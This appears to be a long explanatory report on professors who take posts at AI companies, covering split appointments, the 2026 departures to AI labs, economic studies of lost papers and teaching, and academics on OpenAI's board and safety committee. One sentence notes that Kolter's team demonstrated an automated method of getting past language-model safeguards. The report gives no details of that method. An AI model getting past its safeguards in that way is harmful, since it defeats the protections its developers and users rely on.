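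LeCun's own case is awkward for his defence. By his account, he told Facebook he was happy at NYU and would not leave, so NYU might well have kept him full-time if the company had insisted on a full-time job. But he also thought the new laboratory would attract students and faculty who had hesitated to come to NYU, and the calculation leaves that out.

The danger of losing people was more obvious at Carnegie Mellon in 2018, three years after Uber's hiring. That May, Manuela Veloso, head of its machine learning department, took leave to lead AI research at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. Two months later, the university welcomed Facebook's offer, and its dean of computer science, Andrew Moore, said that Hodgins and Gupta would continue to educate the next generation of AI scientists. By September, Moore had announced that he was leaving too.

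BloombergQuint's *Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You* agrees with LeCun for a related reason. It compares AI professors to a pasture that grows back unless it is overgrazed, and calls the split post the most sustainable model if the professor carries out the usual academic duties and the company helps pay for the professor's research and students. A professor in an 80% post would struggle to carry out those duties.

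### Freedom to publish

Critics also said that company work pulls research away from important questions. Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Axios that an academic might ask how social media changes the way people think, for example, while a social media company might ask whether people use its product longer when others post sad things.

Malik disagreed, telling Axios that Facebook's researchers chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. He was describing his own employer, which he had joined only that year, but Facebook's record of open publication gave his claim some support. Yue (2023), who studied AI researchers with both kinds of post, explains why the effect could go either way. A company can push researchers towards applied problems that benefit it, but it can also give them data, engineers and technical problems they would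 not find at a university.

Facebook's managers could withdraw the freedom Malik described. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI began tightening control over staff publications around 2022, as they turned their research into products. One former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts. This is one person's account, but Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* also describes a decline in openness in AI research.

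Review of this kind matters more for safety research than it did for most of the work at LeCun's laboratory, which GeekWire described as largely separate from the rest of Facebook and focused on long-term research. A paper on a new way to recognise objects poses little risk to the company that publishes it. A paper showing that the company's chatbot will help someone plan an attack can embarrass the company and give ideas to attackers, so managers have both a bad reason and a good reason to delay it. A professor who also works for the company on safety cannot always tell which reason led to the delay.

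A delay in getting the company's permission to publish would harm students more than their supervisors. A tenured professor can wait a year, but a doctoral student who worked on the same project may need the paper to graduate or find a job. A university could reduce this risk by keeping students off projects that need the company's approval, but the students would then lose access to the models and computing power that made the professor's company post attractive.

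Even a company that publishes freely decides when to publish. In March 2021 LeCun announced new Facebook research on fairness in AI. According to The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021), the journalist Hao said that Facebook had timed the paper to coincide with an *MIT Technology Review* article about the company. The research may have been sound, but its release also served the company's public relations.

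### Criticising the employer

The same episode shows how a professor employed by a company may speak about its effects on society. LeCun argued on Twitter that polarisation had fallen in other countries where people used Facebook just as much, and he blamed cable news and talk radio for polarisation in the United States. He may have believed this, but he was also defending his employer on a question outside his own field while holding a chair at NYU. His Facebook job was famous, so readers could take it into account, which would be harder with a professor whose company post was less well known.

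LeCun spoke much more freely about his scientific opinions. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) reports that he had argued since the early days of ChatGPT that making large language models bigger would not lead to human-level intelligence. Meta kept him as chief AI scientist even though it was spending heavily on such models. He criticised its management more harshly once he had left. In January 2026 he called Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's superintelligence work, "inexperienced". The change in tone is weak evidence that Meta had held him back, because Wang was new to the company and LeCun had not had long to criticise him as a colleague.

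Hinton, in contrast, left Google before speaking freely about the dangers of AI. Safety researchers need to criticize a company's technical choices and hold it responsible for harm, but the two cases suggest that professors it employs can do the first more comfortably.

A concurrent appointment makes it easier to leave a lab. Smith (2025) reported LeCun's plan to leave Meta a few weeks after the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and interpreted it as a sign of a fundamental disagreement about the path to more general AI and the role of research. According to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, he remains a professor at NYU and chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded. He had kept his university post through twelve years at Facebook and Meta. A safety researcher with tenure likewise has much less to lose by resigning over a principle than a colleague whose salary comes only from the company.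 The students and junior staff who work with tenured professors seldom have this protection.

### Split posts since 2022

Professors disagree about whether companies have become less willing to share them with universities. Sternlicht writes that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let established academics keep university posts at least part-time. Some of the professors and department heads she interviewed at four American universities in 2025 saw no change in how often such deals were made. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at NYU, said the deals had become less common because companies now offered millions of dollars for a full-time commitment and wanted researchers to work on proprietary technology.

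Bari's explanation is plausible, because a company with secrets has more to fear from an employee who spends two days a week talking to students than a company that publishes everything does. But nobody in the article gives a count of split posts, and everyone Sternlicht interviewed had stayed in academia, so they may know less about the offers that other professors accepted.

Some researchers still held split posts at the end of 2021. Facebook (2021) described a research manager, Shawndra Hill, who was also a part-time senior lecturer in marketing at Columbia University. In the same article, a colleague who had left academia praised the chance to focus on research at Facebook but said she missed teaching and mentoring students.

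In a newer arrangement, the company job comes first. Mireshghallah accepted a faculty job at Carnegie Mellon but went to work first at humans&, an AI start-up. She writes in *Why I Joined humans&* that people now assume the money and access will keep someone in her position from ever returning to a university. She says she fully intends to start the faculty job and that she has already begun recruiting students and working with people at Carnegie Mellon.

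Professors describe similar gains from working inside a company. Malik mentioned data, computing power and less time chasing grants, and LeCun mentioned help from engineers. Mireshghallah writes that the start-up has given her more energy and that her two roles reinforce each other. All of them chose these jobs, and professors who regretted the arrangement have less reason to write about it. Mireshghallah had also not yet had to combine the company job with a full teaching load.

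## Faculty departures to AI companies: the 2026 wave and two decades of data

Some professors who join an AI company stop teaching, either by resigning from the university or by taking a leave of absence. In 2026 enough of them did so that journalists compiled lists. Economists have traced earlier departures through employment records, patents and papers, and their results give some idea of what universities and the public lose. Very little of this evidence concerns safety researchers.

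### The professors who left in 2026

In July 2026, The Atlantic identified more than 80 current or former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. *Intelligenza artificiale* (De Agostini, 2026), an Italian summary of the article, adds that observers thought the true number was higher. The count includes former professors, apparently regardless of when they moved, so it does not show how many left in 2026.

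Anthropic's recent recruits included an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland, a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin and the head of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science. OpenAI hired mathematicians and physicists, some of them specialists in black holes and string theory. Meta hired at least three computer science professors within a few weeks.

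The Information, a technology news site, published its own list the same month. According to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of that report by 张 (Zhang), Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March. In July Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois joined Meta. Zhang places Barkeshli at the University of Virginia, but he may be the Maryland physicist in The Atlantic's article, so combining the two lists could count him twice.

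Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026. He is well placed to see them, but neither list has a comparable 2025 figure to show the size of the rise.

Most of the professors whose university status is known are on leave.

| Professor | Subject and university | Company | University status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematics, Toronto | OpenAI | On leave |
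| Chad Jones | Economics, Stanford | Anthropic | On leave |
| Anton Korinek | Economics, Virginia | Anthropic | On leave |
| Alex Imas | Economics, Chicago | Google | On leave |
| Rahul Jain | Reinforcement learning, Southern California | Google DeepMind | On leave |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy, Illinois | Anthropic | On leave, then leaving for good in autumn 2026 |

While a professor is on leave, the university loses their teaching, and the department usually cannot fill the post permanently. De Agostini reports that universities have cancelled courses because they had nobody to teach them. A resignation at least frees the salary for a new appointment.

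A leave can also turn into a resignation. Levinstein, an associate professor who works on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, first went to Anthropic on leave. In March, Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that he would give up his post at Illinois to stay at Anthropic. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to do the same. He said he would find it very hard to give up a company's research resources and return to students with very little equipment.

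Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider in September that she worried about losing faculty to AI companies. Two of her professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this year. According to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), the companies attract academics with computing power, data and the prospect of an initial public offering.

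### Why companies hire economists, philosophers and mathematicians

AI companies used to recruit mainly from computer science and related fields. Tiku (2026) writes in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that they now also hire from economics, philosophy and public policy, as the public grows anxious about AI's effects on society. Between May and July 2026, Google hired Imas, and Anthropic hired Jones and Korinek. All three study the effect of AI on jobs. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University.

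The companies want these economists to produce research that officials and executives will use. Jack Clark, who runs Anthropic's internal think tank, said it produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Molly Kinder, who heads an organisation that studies AI and work, expects the new recruits to press their employers to release more data. But she said that few experts both know the technology well and have the public's trust, and that the public will lose something if these three cannot speak freely.

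Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa who now chairs a political campaign fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, thinks they cannot. He compared the economists' position to that of a scientist who joins Exxon and wants to write about climate change. He also said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

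Researchers usually join companies for access to data, but an AI company's data may not answer questions about job losses. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share records of how people use ChatGPT. When policymakers asked her about job losses, however, she had to explain that they could learn only part of the answer from a worker's conversations with a chatbot. They would learn more by watching an employer redesign its work to do without that worker, which an economist can study without a post at an AI company.

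All three economists had already published research on the potential economic benefits of advanced AI. Hiring them would fit industrial selection, in which a company supports researchers whose existing approach suits it. A simpler explanation is that the companies wanted well-known economists of AI, most of whom have probably written about its benefits. Three appointments are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

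Philosophers at AI companies work closer to safety. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) describes their work as interpreting how models behave, aligning models with human values and advising on how people should treat them. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and Iason Gabriel leads Google DeepMind's work on AI and morality. Google DeepMind recently hired Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge to study machine consciousness and relationships between people and AI.

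Some of these hires did not come from philosophy departments. Askell came to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Carlsmith from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies were hiring people who probe the issues, not just people suited to public relations. He taught Shevlin when Shevlin was a doctoral student, so he knows the quality of at least one recruit but is not a disinterested judge.

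The best-known move to a safety team in 2026 was by Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematics professor at the University of Toronto. Minutes after winning a Fields Medal in July, he told a press conference that he would soon start work in OpenAI's safety division.

### Pay and movement in US employment records

The most detailed evidence on earlier departures comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. Most earlier studies traced researchers through their papers, so they missed people who stopped publishing when they joined a company. Akcigit and colleagues could still track these people because they linked an index of papers to employment records held by the US Census Bureau.

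To make the link, they looked for people with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution listed on each paper. When a match was doubtful, they checked whether the person had worked there within two years of publication. This identified 63% of the authorships in their data, and the share stayed stable over the period.

They define an AI researcher as anyone who published more in AI, or in a related field such as data science, than in any other field. People enter the data with their first paper, so the sample includes many doctoral students as well as professors. "Industry" covers every employer, including hospitals, other than colleges, universities and business schools.

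Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Over the same period, its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%, but its share of papers rose only from 27% to 32%.

Pay for the top earners rose much faster in industry. The table gives researchers' annual earnings at about the 99th percentile, in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
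| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | About $1.5 million |

The gap grew fivefold among AI researchers, but by only 75% among scientists in general. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised share options and any later rise in the value of employees' shares.

The table compares different people, so $1.5 million is not the raise that a typical professor would get by moving. Akcigit and colleagues estimate separately that, three years after a move to industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than they would have if their pay had followed that of similar researchers who changed universities. For scientists in general, the figure was 23%.

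The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% in the early 2010s to 3.4% by 2021. In 2021 it was 6.6% for those under 40 and 1.1% for those aged 40 or over. At those rates, about 29% of the younger group and about 5% of the older group would leave within five years. Many of the younger group were probably students or postdocs whom universities never expected to keep, so the older group's rate is a better guide to established professors such as those who left in 2026.

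*How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a more dramatic figure from a study of nearly seven million papers. In the study's model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to leave for a company within a year as ten-year veterans with average citation counts. The ratio is high partly because the veterans hardly ever leave. If one in 2,000 veterans left each year, one in 20 of the highly cited younger researchers would.

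### What happened to papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues also measured how a move changed what researchers produced. They compared researchers who left a university for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year, because people who change jobs may differ from people who stay. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, and they followed both groups for several years before and after.

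Three years after moving to industry, the researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group and obtained 530% more patents. Their chance of publishing any paper in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from a starting level of 65%.

The increase in patents looks larger than it is because researchers had so few to begin with. Before moving, researchers who went to industry averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applied to those averages, the estimates imply a drop from about two papers a year to three every four years, and a rise from one patent every 17 years to one every two or three. For each researcher who moves, the public loses more than one paper a year and the company gains about a third of a patent a year.

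The patent estimate is also much less certain. Based on the reported standard errors, the 95% range is roughly 57% to 71% for the fall in papers and roughly 120% to 1,700% for the rise in patents. It is safe to conclude that patenting rose, but not that it rose sixfold.

The two groups had followed similar publication trends before the moves, which makes it less likely that the researchers who went to industry were already publishing less each year. Some may still have decided to stop writing papers and chosen a company for that reason, in which case the move would be a result of that decision as well as a cause of the fall in publications.

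The estimates cover only people who stayed outside universities for about four years after moving. The 65% figure therefore applies to people like Levinstein if he stays in industry, but may not apply to professors on leave in 2026 who return after a year or two.

### What data ending in 2021 cannot show

The study's data stop before the release of ChatGPT and the hiring that followed. Pay has risen since then, at least for a few people. Sanders and Schneier mention a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years, but it went to a start-up co-founder and is a poor guide to what professors can expect.

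Akcigit and colleagues found that, after 2017, more young researchers moved to firms that were over 20 years old and had more than 1,000 employees, while moves to other firms stayed flat. This pattern may no longer hold, because OpenAI and Anthropic, both much younger than 20 years, recruited many of the professors who left in 2026.

The fall in publishing could now be larger or smaller than 65%. Some companies tightened their control over staff publications from about 2022, which would make the fall larger. But De Agostini reports that the papers companies still release tend to be about safety rather than what their most advanced models can do. A professor who joins a safety team may therefore publish more than one who joins a team building models, though the company still decides which safety findings to release.

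Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term research on safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons. They do not test this judgement with their data, and they do not claim to know how many AI researchers should work in universities.

### What students lose when professors leave

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year, in a study published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, 149 of these professors took jobs in industry and 62 left to found start-ups.

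A professor can leave for a start-up and end up at a large company within a few years. Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington founded Turi, a start-up that grew out of a university project on open-source machine learning software. 이 (Lee) recounts in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원* that Apple bought Turi in 2016 and made him its head of machine learning. Whether a professor is counted as leaving for a start-up or for a large company can depend on when the person counting checks.

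Gofman and Jin's main finding is that after professors left a university, fewer of its later students founded AI companies. If the departures caused this, it was probably because the students learned less about AI. A professor can teach a thousand students over a few years but has only a handful in the laboratory, so the loss could reach far beyond doctoral students.

The cause could also run the other way. A professor might leave because the department was already declining or because the local market for start-ups had slumped, and either could reduce the number of student companies even if nobody had left. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare students who graduated just before a departure with those who arrived just after it. A local slump would affect both groups, but only the later group would have missed the professor's teaching. Researchers could also check whether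 the number of student start-ups was already falling before the professor left.

The study measures companies founded by students. Even if departures caused the fall, the findings would support a concern about teaching but would not be direct evidence of how much independent safety research a university produces.

### How little of the evidence concerns safety researchers

Neither large study counts safety researchers separately. Akcigit and colleagues sorted papers into seven fields, including machine learning, computer vision and data science, none of which is safety. Gofman and Jin counted AI professors of all kinds. The journalists' lists from 2026 give the professors' employers and subjects, but give no count of how many had worked on safety.

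A move to a company's safety team does not always take a safety researcher out of a university. Tsimerman, who left Toronto for OpenAI's safety division, is a mathematician changing subject, so his move was no obvious loss to independent safety research. Bo Li's move to Meta was a more direct loss because she had worked on AI safety at her university.

To measure the loss, researchers would need to list professors who had published on safety, find where each now works, and compare what they published before and after moving. Publication records alone would lose track of people who stopped publishing. The Census link that Akcigit and colleagues built could follow them if the team added a category for safety and extended the data beyond 2021.

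### The arguments for leaving and for staying

Professors who leave often say that they cannot do the work they want at a university. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), cites supporting figures: academic laboratories built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but less than 10% in the 2020s.

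These figures show why a professor who wants to study the newest models might need a company's help, but not that the professor must become its employee. A university researcher with model access could do some of the same work and keep the right to criticise the company, although the company could withdraw the access.

Defenders of leaving also argue that people return with new skills. Gonzalez described the ideal as professors gaining experience in industry and bringing it back to the classroom, but he doubted that this would last. The older data give his doubt some support, since about 70% of the researchers who moved to industry were still there five years later. That figure includes many young researchers who had no university post waiting for them, so professors on leave may return more often, though nobody has published a count of how many do.

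Confidentiality duties may also prevent a returning professor from teaching the most useful things they learned at the company, and the professor may still own shares in it.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argue for staying in academia and warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They call the concentration of AI knowledge inside companies the "Silicon Tower". People at the labs use models that are months ahead of anything the public has. Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day that its median researcher works.

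Chandar and Frazier's premise that the labs know far more than everyone else can also be a reason to leave a university, since a professor may learn most by joining a lab. The loss to the public comes from many such departures together, and one professor who stays prevents little of it. The case for staying is therefore stronger when made to universities and governments, which can affect many decisions at once, than when made to one professor with an offer.

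In their full essay, also posted on the website Schneier on Security as *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Sanders and Schneier advise universities not to try to match company salaries. They want universities to raise the pay of graduate students and postdocs, limit pay rises for star professors, and have promotion committees reward public service, such as advising governments and maintaining free software. As a model for research, they point to Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions whose developers have published its weights, data and methods.

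They argue that intellectual freedom can make up for some of the difference in pay, and cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than jobs that forbid it. But Akcigit and colleagues found a 63% gain, and taking 20% off a salary that is 63% higher still leaves it about 30% higher. The freedom to publish might decide a close choice, but it will not keep many people who care mostly about pay, and it will not give safety researchers a frontier model to study.

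Public models such as Apertus would help the researchers who stay, because researchers can study these models without a company's permission. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, warned that departures to companies with closed models would weaken open AI development in the West. Koyejo had supervised a Stanford student who developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain had worked on training methods for small open models. When such people leave, the researchers who remain may have fewer good models to test.

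Some people in industry want to help academics stay. Bratton, in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, reports that Andy Konwinski, who co-founded both companies, encourages academics to do research they publish openly. His support could help, but it would also make academics depend on another wealthy person from the industry.

The offers can also influence professors who never accept one. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that just knowing companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and recommend. He said most people on his former office floor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had some idea of a future at Anthropic. This is one person's impression, and studies that compare people before and after they move cannot detect the effect, because it would also change the work of people who stay.

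In May 2026 Casper publicly promised never to work for a large technology company. He said he was prompted by a friend who works in Congress and who claimed that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. If the friend is right, professors who stay independent could lose influence as well as money. Casper would still accept money from an AI lab if it came through a third party, because federal research funding has become uncertain and he finds it hard to do AI research without touching anything questionable.

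## Academics on OpenAI's board: Helen Toner and Zico Kolter

Academics can help run an AI company by joining its board of directors, without taking a job there. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, was on OpenAI's board in 2023 when she published a paper that Sam Altman, the chief executive, considered harmful to the company. Since 2024, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

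OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the charity's board stayed in control. The directors therefore owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors, which gave a director who criticised the company in public a better defence than she would have had at an ordinary business.

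### Toner's paper

Toner worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology policy. In October 2023 the centre published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They argued that governments and companies can use costly signals to convince others that they mean what they say about AI. A costly signal is a statement or action that makes the sender lose something if they go back on it. A company that loses sales by holding back a product gives outsiders more reason to believe it is careful than one that only promises to be, because a promise is easy to make.

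CSET lists four kinds of costly signal in its summary of the paper.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, over time | Continued checks on how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

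The paper's third case study covered companies that release large language models. It credited OpenAI with publishing a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but argued that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed this. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had held back its Claude chatbot until another company released something similar. The paper took this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused, and classed the delay as an instalment cost.

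A director of OpenAI had said in print that a competitor had behaved more responsibly, though the comparison took up a small part of a paper written for policymakers, and the paper's summary names neither company. The comparison was open to dispute, because a company can delay a product for reasons other than safety. CSET's summary warns that companies do not intend every signal they send, and that officials may misread them.

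### Altman's objection and the crisis of November 2023

That November, the *New York Times* reported that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. He told colleagues that it was dangerous to OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic paper.

Altman had some reason to worry, because a regulator or a rival's lawyer could quote a director's criticism as if it were an admission by the company, and directors usually raise their criticisms in the boardroom. But Toner wrote the paper in her university job, for officials who had to decide which companies to believe. An AI policy researcher who cannot compare the leading companies will struggle to do that job, and the university loses some of the work it pays for.

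On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Toner left the board as part of the settlement. Another academic, the Harvard economist Larry Summers, joined the board and stayed until November 2025. Fortune (2023) described him as aware of AI's risks to jobs but convinced that it would bring "very large benefits", a view close to Altman's.

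In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. On her account, the paper mattered mainly because Altman's reaction gave the directors another reason to distrust him.

OpenAI's account relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board received in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between him and the old board, and did not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman then said he should have shown more grace in dealing with a former director who he believed had been harming OpenAI.

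Both sides say that lost trust led to Altman's dismissal, and neither says that the paper did. They disagree about whether Altman misled the other directors about Toner, and a published summary cannot settle that. It is undisputed that a chief executive told a university researcher that her published work was damaging to his company, and this may matter more to other academics considering a seat on a company's board.

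### Kolter's appointment

In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired both the committee and the board. The other members were Altman, Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Altman would therefore help review safety decisions for which he was responsible as chief executive.

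OpenAI formed the committee after a series of departures from its safety staff. Ilya Sutskever, who had sold DNNresearch to Google with Geoffrey Hinton and later co-founded OpenAI, left that month. His colleague Jan Leike also left, and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products".

In August, OpenAI (2024) appointed Kolter to the board and the committee. He heads Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department and studies how to make AI systems robust, meaning hard to fool or break. In 2023 his team publicly demonstrated an automated way to get past the safeguards of large language models. He also knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

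When Kolter joined OpenAI's board, he already ran his department, was chief expert at the German engineering company Bosch, and was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan AI, an AI security start-up he had co-founded. The board seat added another possible conflict of commitment. *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, published by the university, presents the appointment as good news and does not mention how the university would manage the possible conflict. In it, Kolter says he looks forward to helping to "guide the amazing work being done at OpenAI".

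In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, interpreted the change as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. The committee, which four months earlier had advised the board, also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company dealt with the committee's concerns.

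| Date | Chair | Other members | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor | Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman; Paul Nakasone from June and Kolter from August | Recommendations to the board |
| September 2024 | Kolter | D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Supervising evaluations and delaying launches |
| October 2025 | Kolter | Three other directors, including Nakasone | The same, now also in agreements with two states |
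| September 2026 | Kolter | Paul Christiano joins | The same |

### The 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, that would no longer be controlled by OpenAI's charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could intervene because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

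After a year of negotiations, OpenAI kept the charity in control. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group. Both states agreed not to object, on conditions that include several about Kolter's committee:

- It remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees safety and security in the development and release of models.
- It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
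- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Kolter was to be the first chair under the agreements.
- On questions of safety and security, its members may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI also requires the company to give the committee a contractual right to approve its actions on safety and security. This looks like a veto, but its extent is uncertain because the right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the memorandum refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 for the committee's authority.

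OpenAI had not published that resolution when Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) appeared. Its signatories include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had campaigned against the original plan. They call the committee's approval rights the most important improvement on that plan, but want OpenAI to publish the resolution so the public can see how far the rights go.

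Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers his committee already had. The attorneys general can now hold OpenAI to those powers and could go to court if it ignored them. However, the memorandum does not require California's consent to a change in the committee's authority, only advance notice from the Foundation to the attorney general if the change is material. Most of the people who would vote on such a change were also directors of the company in October 2025.

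Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, though the two sides dispute its motives. The dismissal collapsed within days, which supports Weissman's view more than it refutes it. The 2025 agreements give the charity a narrower power that it might find easier to use, because delaying one model is less likely to set off a revolt by staff and investors than dismissing the chief executive.

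### What the committee can find out

A committee can stop an unsafe release only if it learns about the danger in time. Toner said in the same podcast that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter.

The agreements address this by giving Kolter observer rights. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the board regularly receives, plus any further information it gets about safety and security. But he can learn only what the directors know through these rights, so if managers again failed to tell the directors about a release, he would not learn of it this way either.

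Another provision of the memorandum, which may be more useful, lets the Foundation ask for reasonable access to the company's models, research and employees for free. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two organisations about what the Foundation needs. The committee could use this right to have someone repeat an important test instead of relying on the company's report of the result.

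Kolter's committee needs staff to oversee OpenAI. In 2024 it worked alongside the company's own technical experts, who know the models best but depend on OpenAI for their jobs. Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors cannot oversee a company with thousands of employees by themselves, and asks for full-time staff and outside experts. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who signed that statement, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" and thought Kolter was a good choice to run the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him at his home during its legal fight with Elon Musk.

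### What independence requires

California's memorandum defines an independent director as someone who is not an employee or manager and has no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. A majority of the company's board must meet this definition, and the board itself decides who does. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the board will interpret the definition too narrowly, since some directors whom OpenAI already calls independent have business ties to it through other organisations.

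The definition does not apply to Kolter because he does not sit on the company's board. His independence depends on that separation and on his duty to the Foundation's mission. The memorandum calls for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies across OpenAI, but it doesn't state what outside interests the committee's chair may have or whether he may own OpenAI shares.

It also does not cover whether OpenAI pays Kolter. Neither announcement of his appointment mentions pay, and nor does O'Brien's article. Readers can check, because American charities must publish a tax return listing what they and related organisations pay their directors. The form of any payment would matter as much as the amount, since a fixed fee gives a director some reason to keep the post, while shares would give Kolter, as chair, a personal stake in the releases he reviews.

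In October 2025, every OpenAI Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company, including the other three members of his committee. All four had to consider only the mission on safety questions, but three of them also sat on the company's board, which has to consider shareholders on most other questions. California requires directors with both roles to take annual training to remind them which duty applies. The company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers.

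Both states wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who serves only on its board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He joined Kolter's committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment meets Delaware's condition of two such directors. Under California's memorandum, a "current" director is to serve only on the Foundation's board, which, read strictly, means that someone from the 2025 board must also give up their seat at the company.

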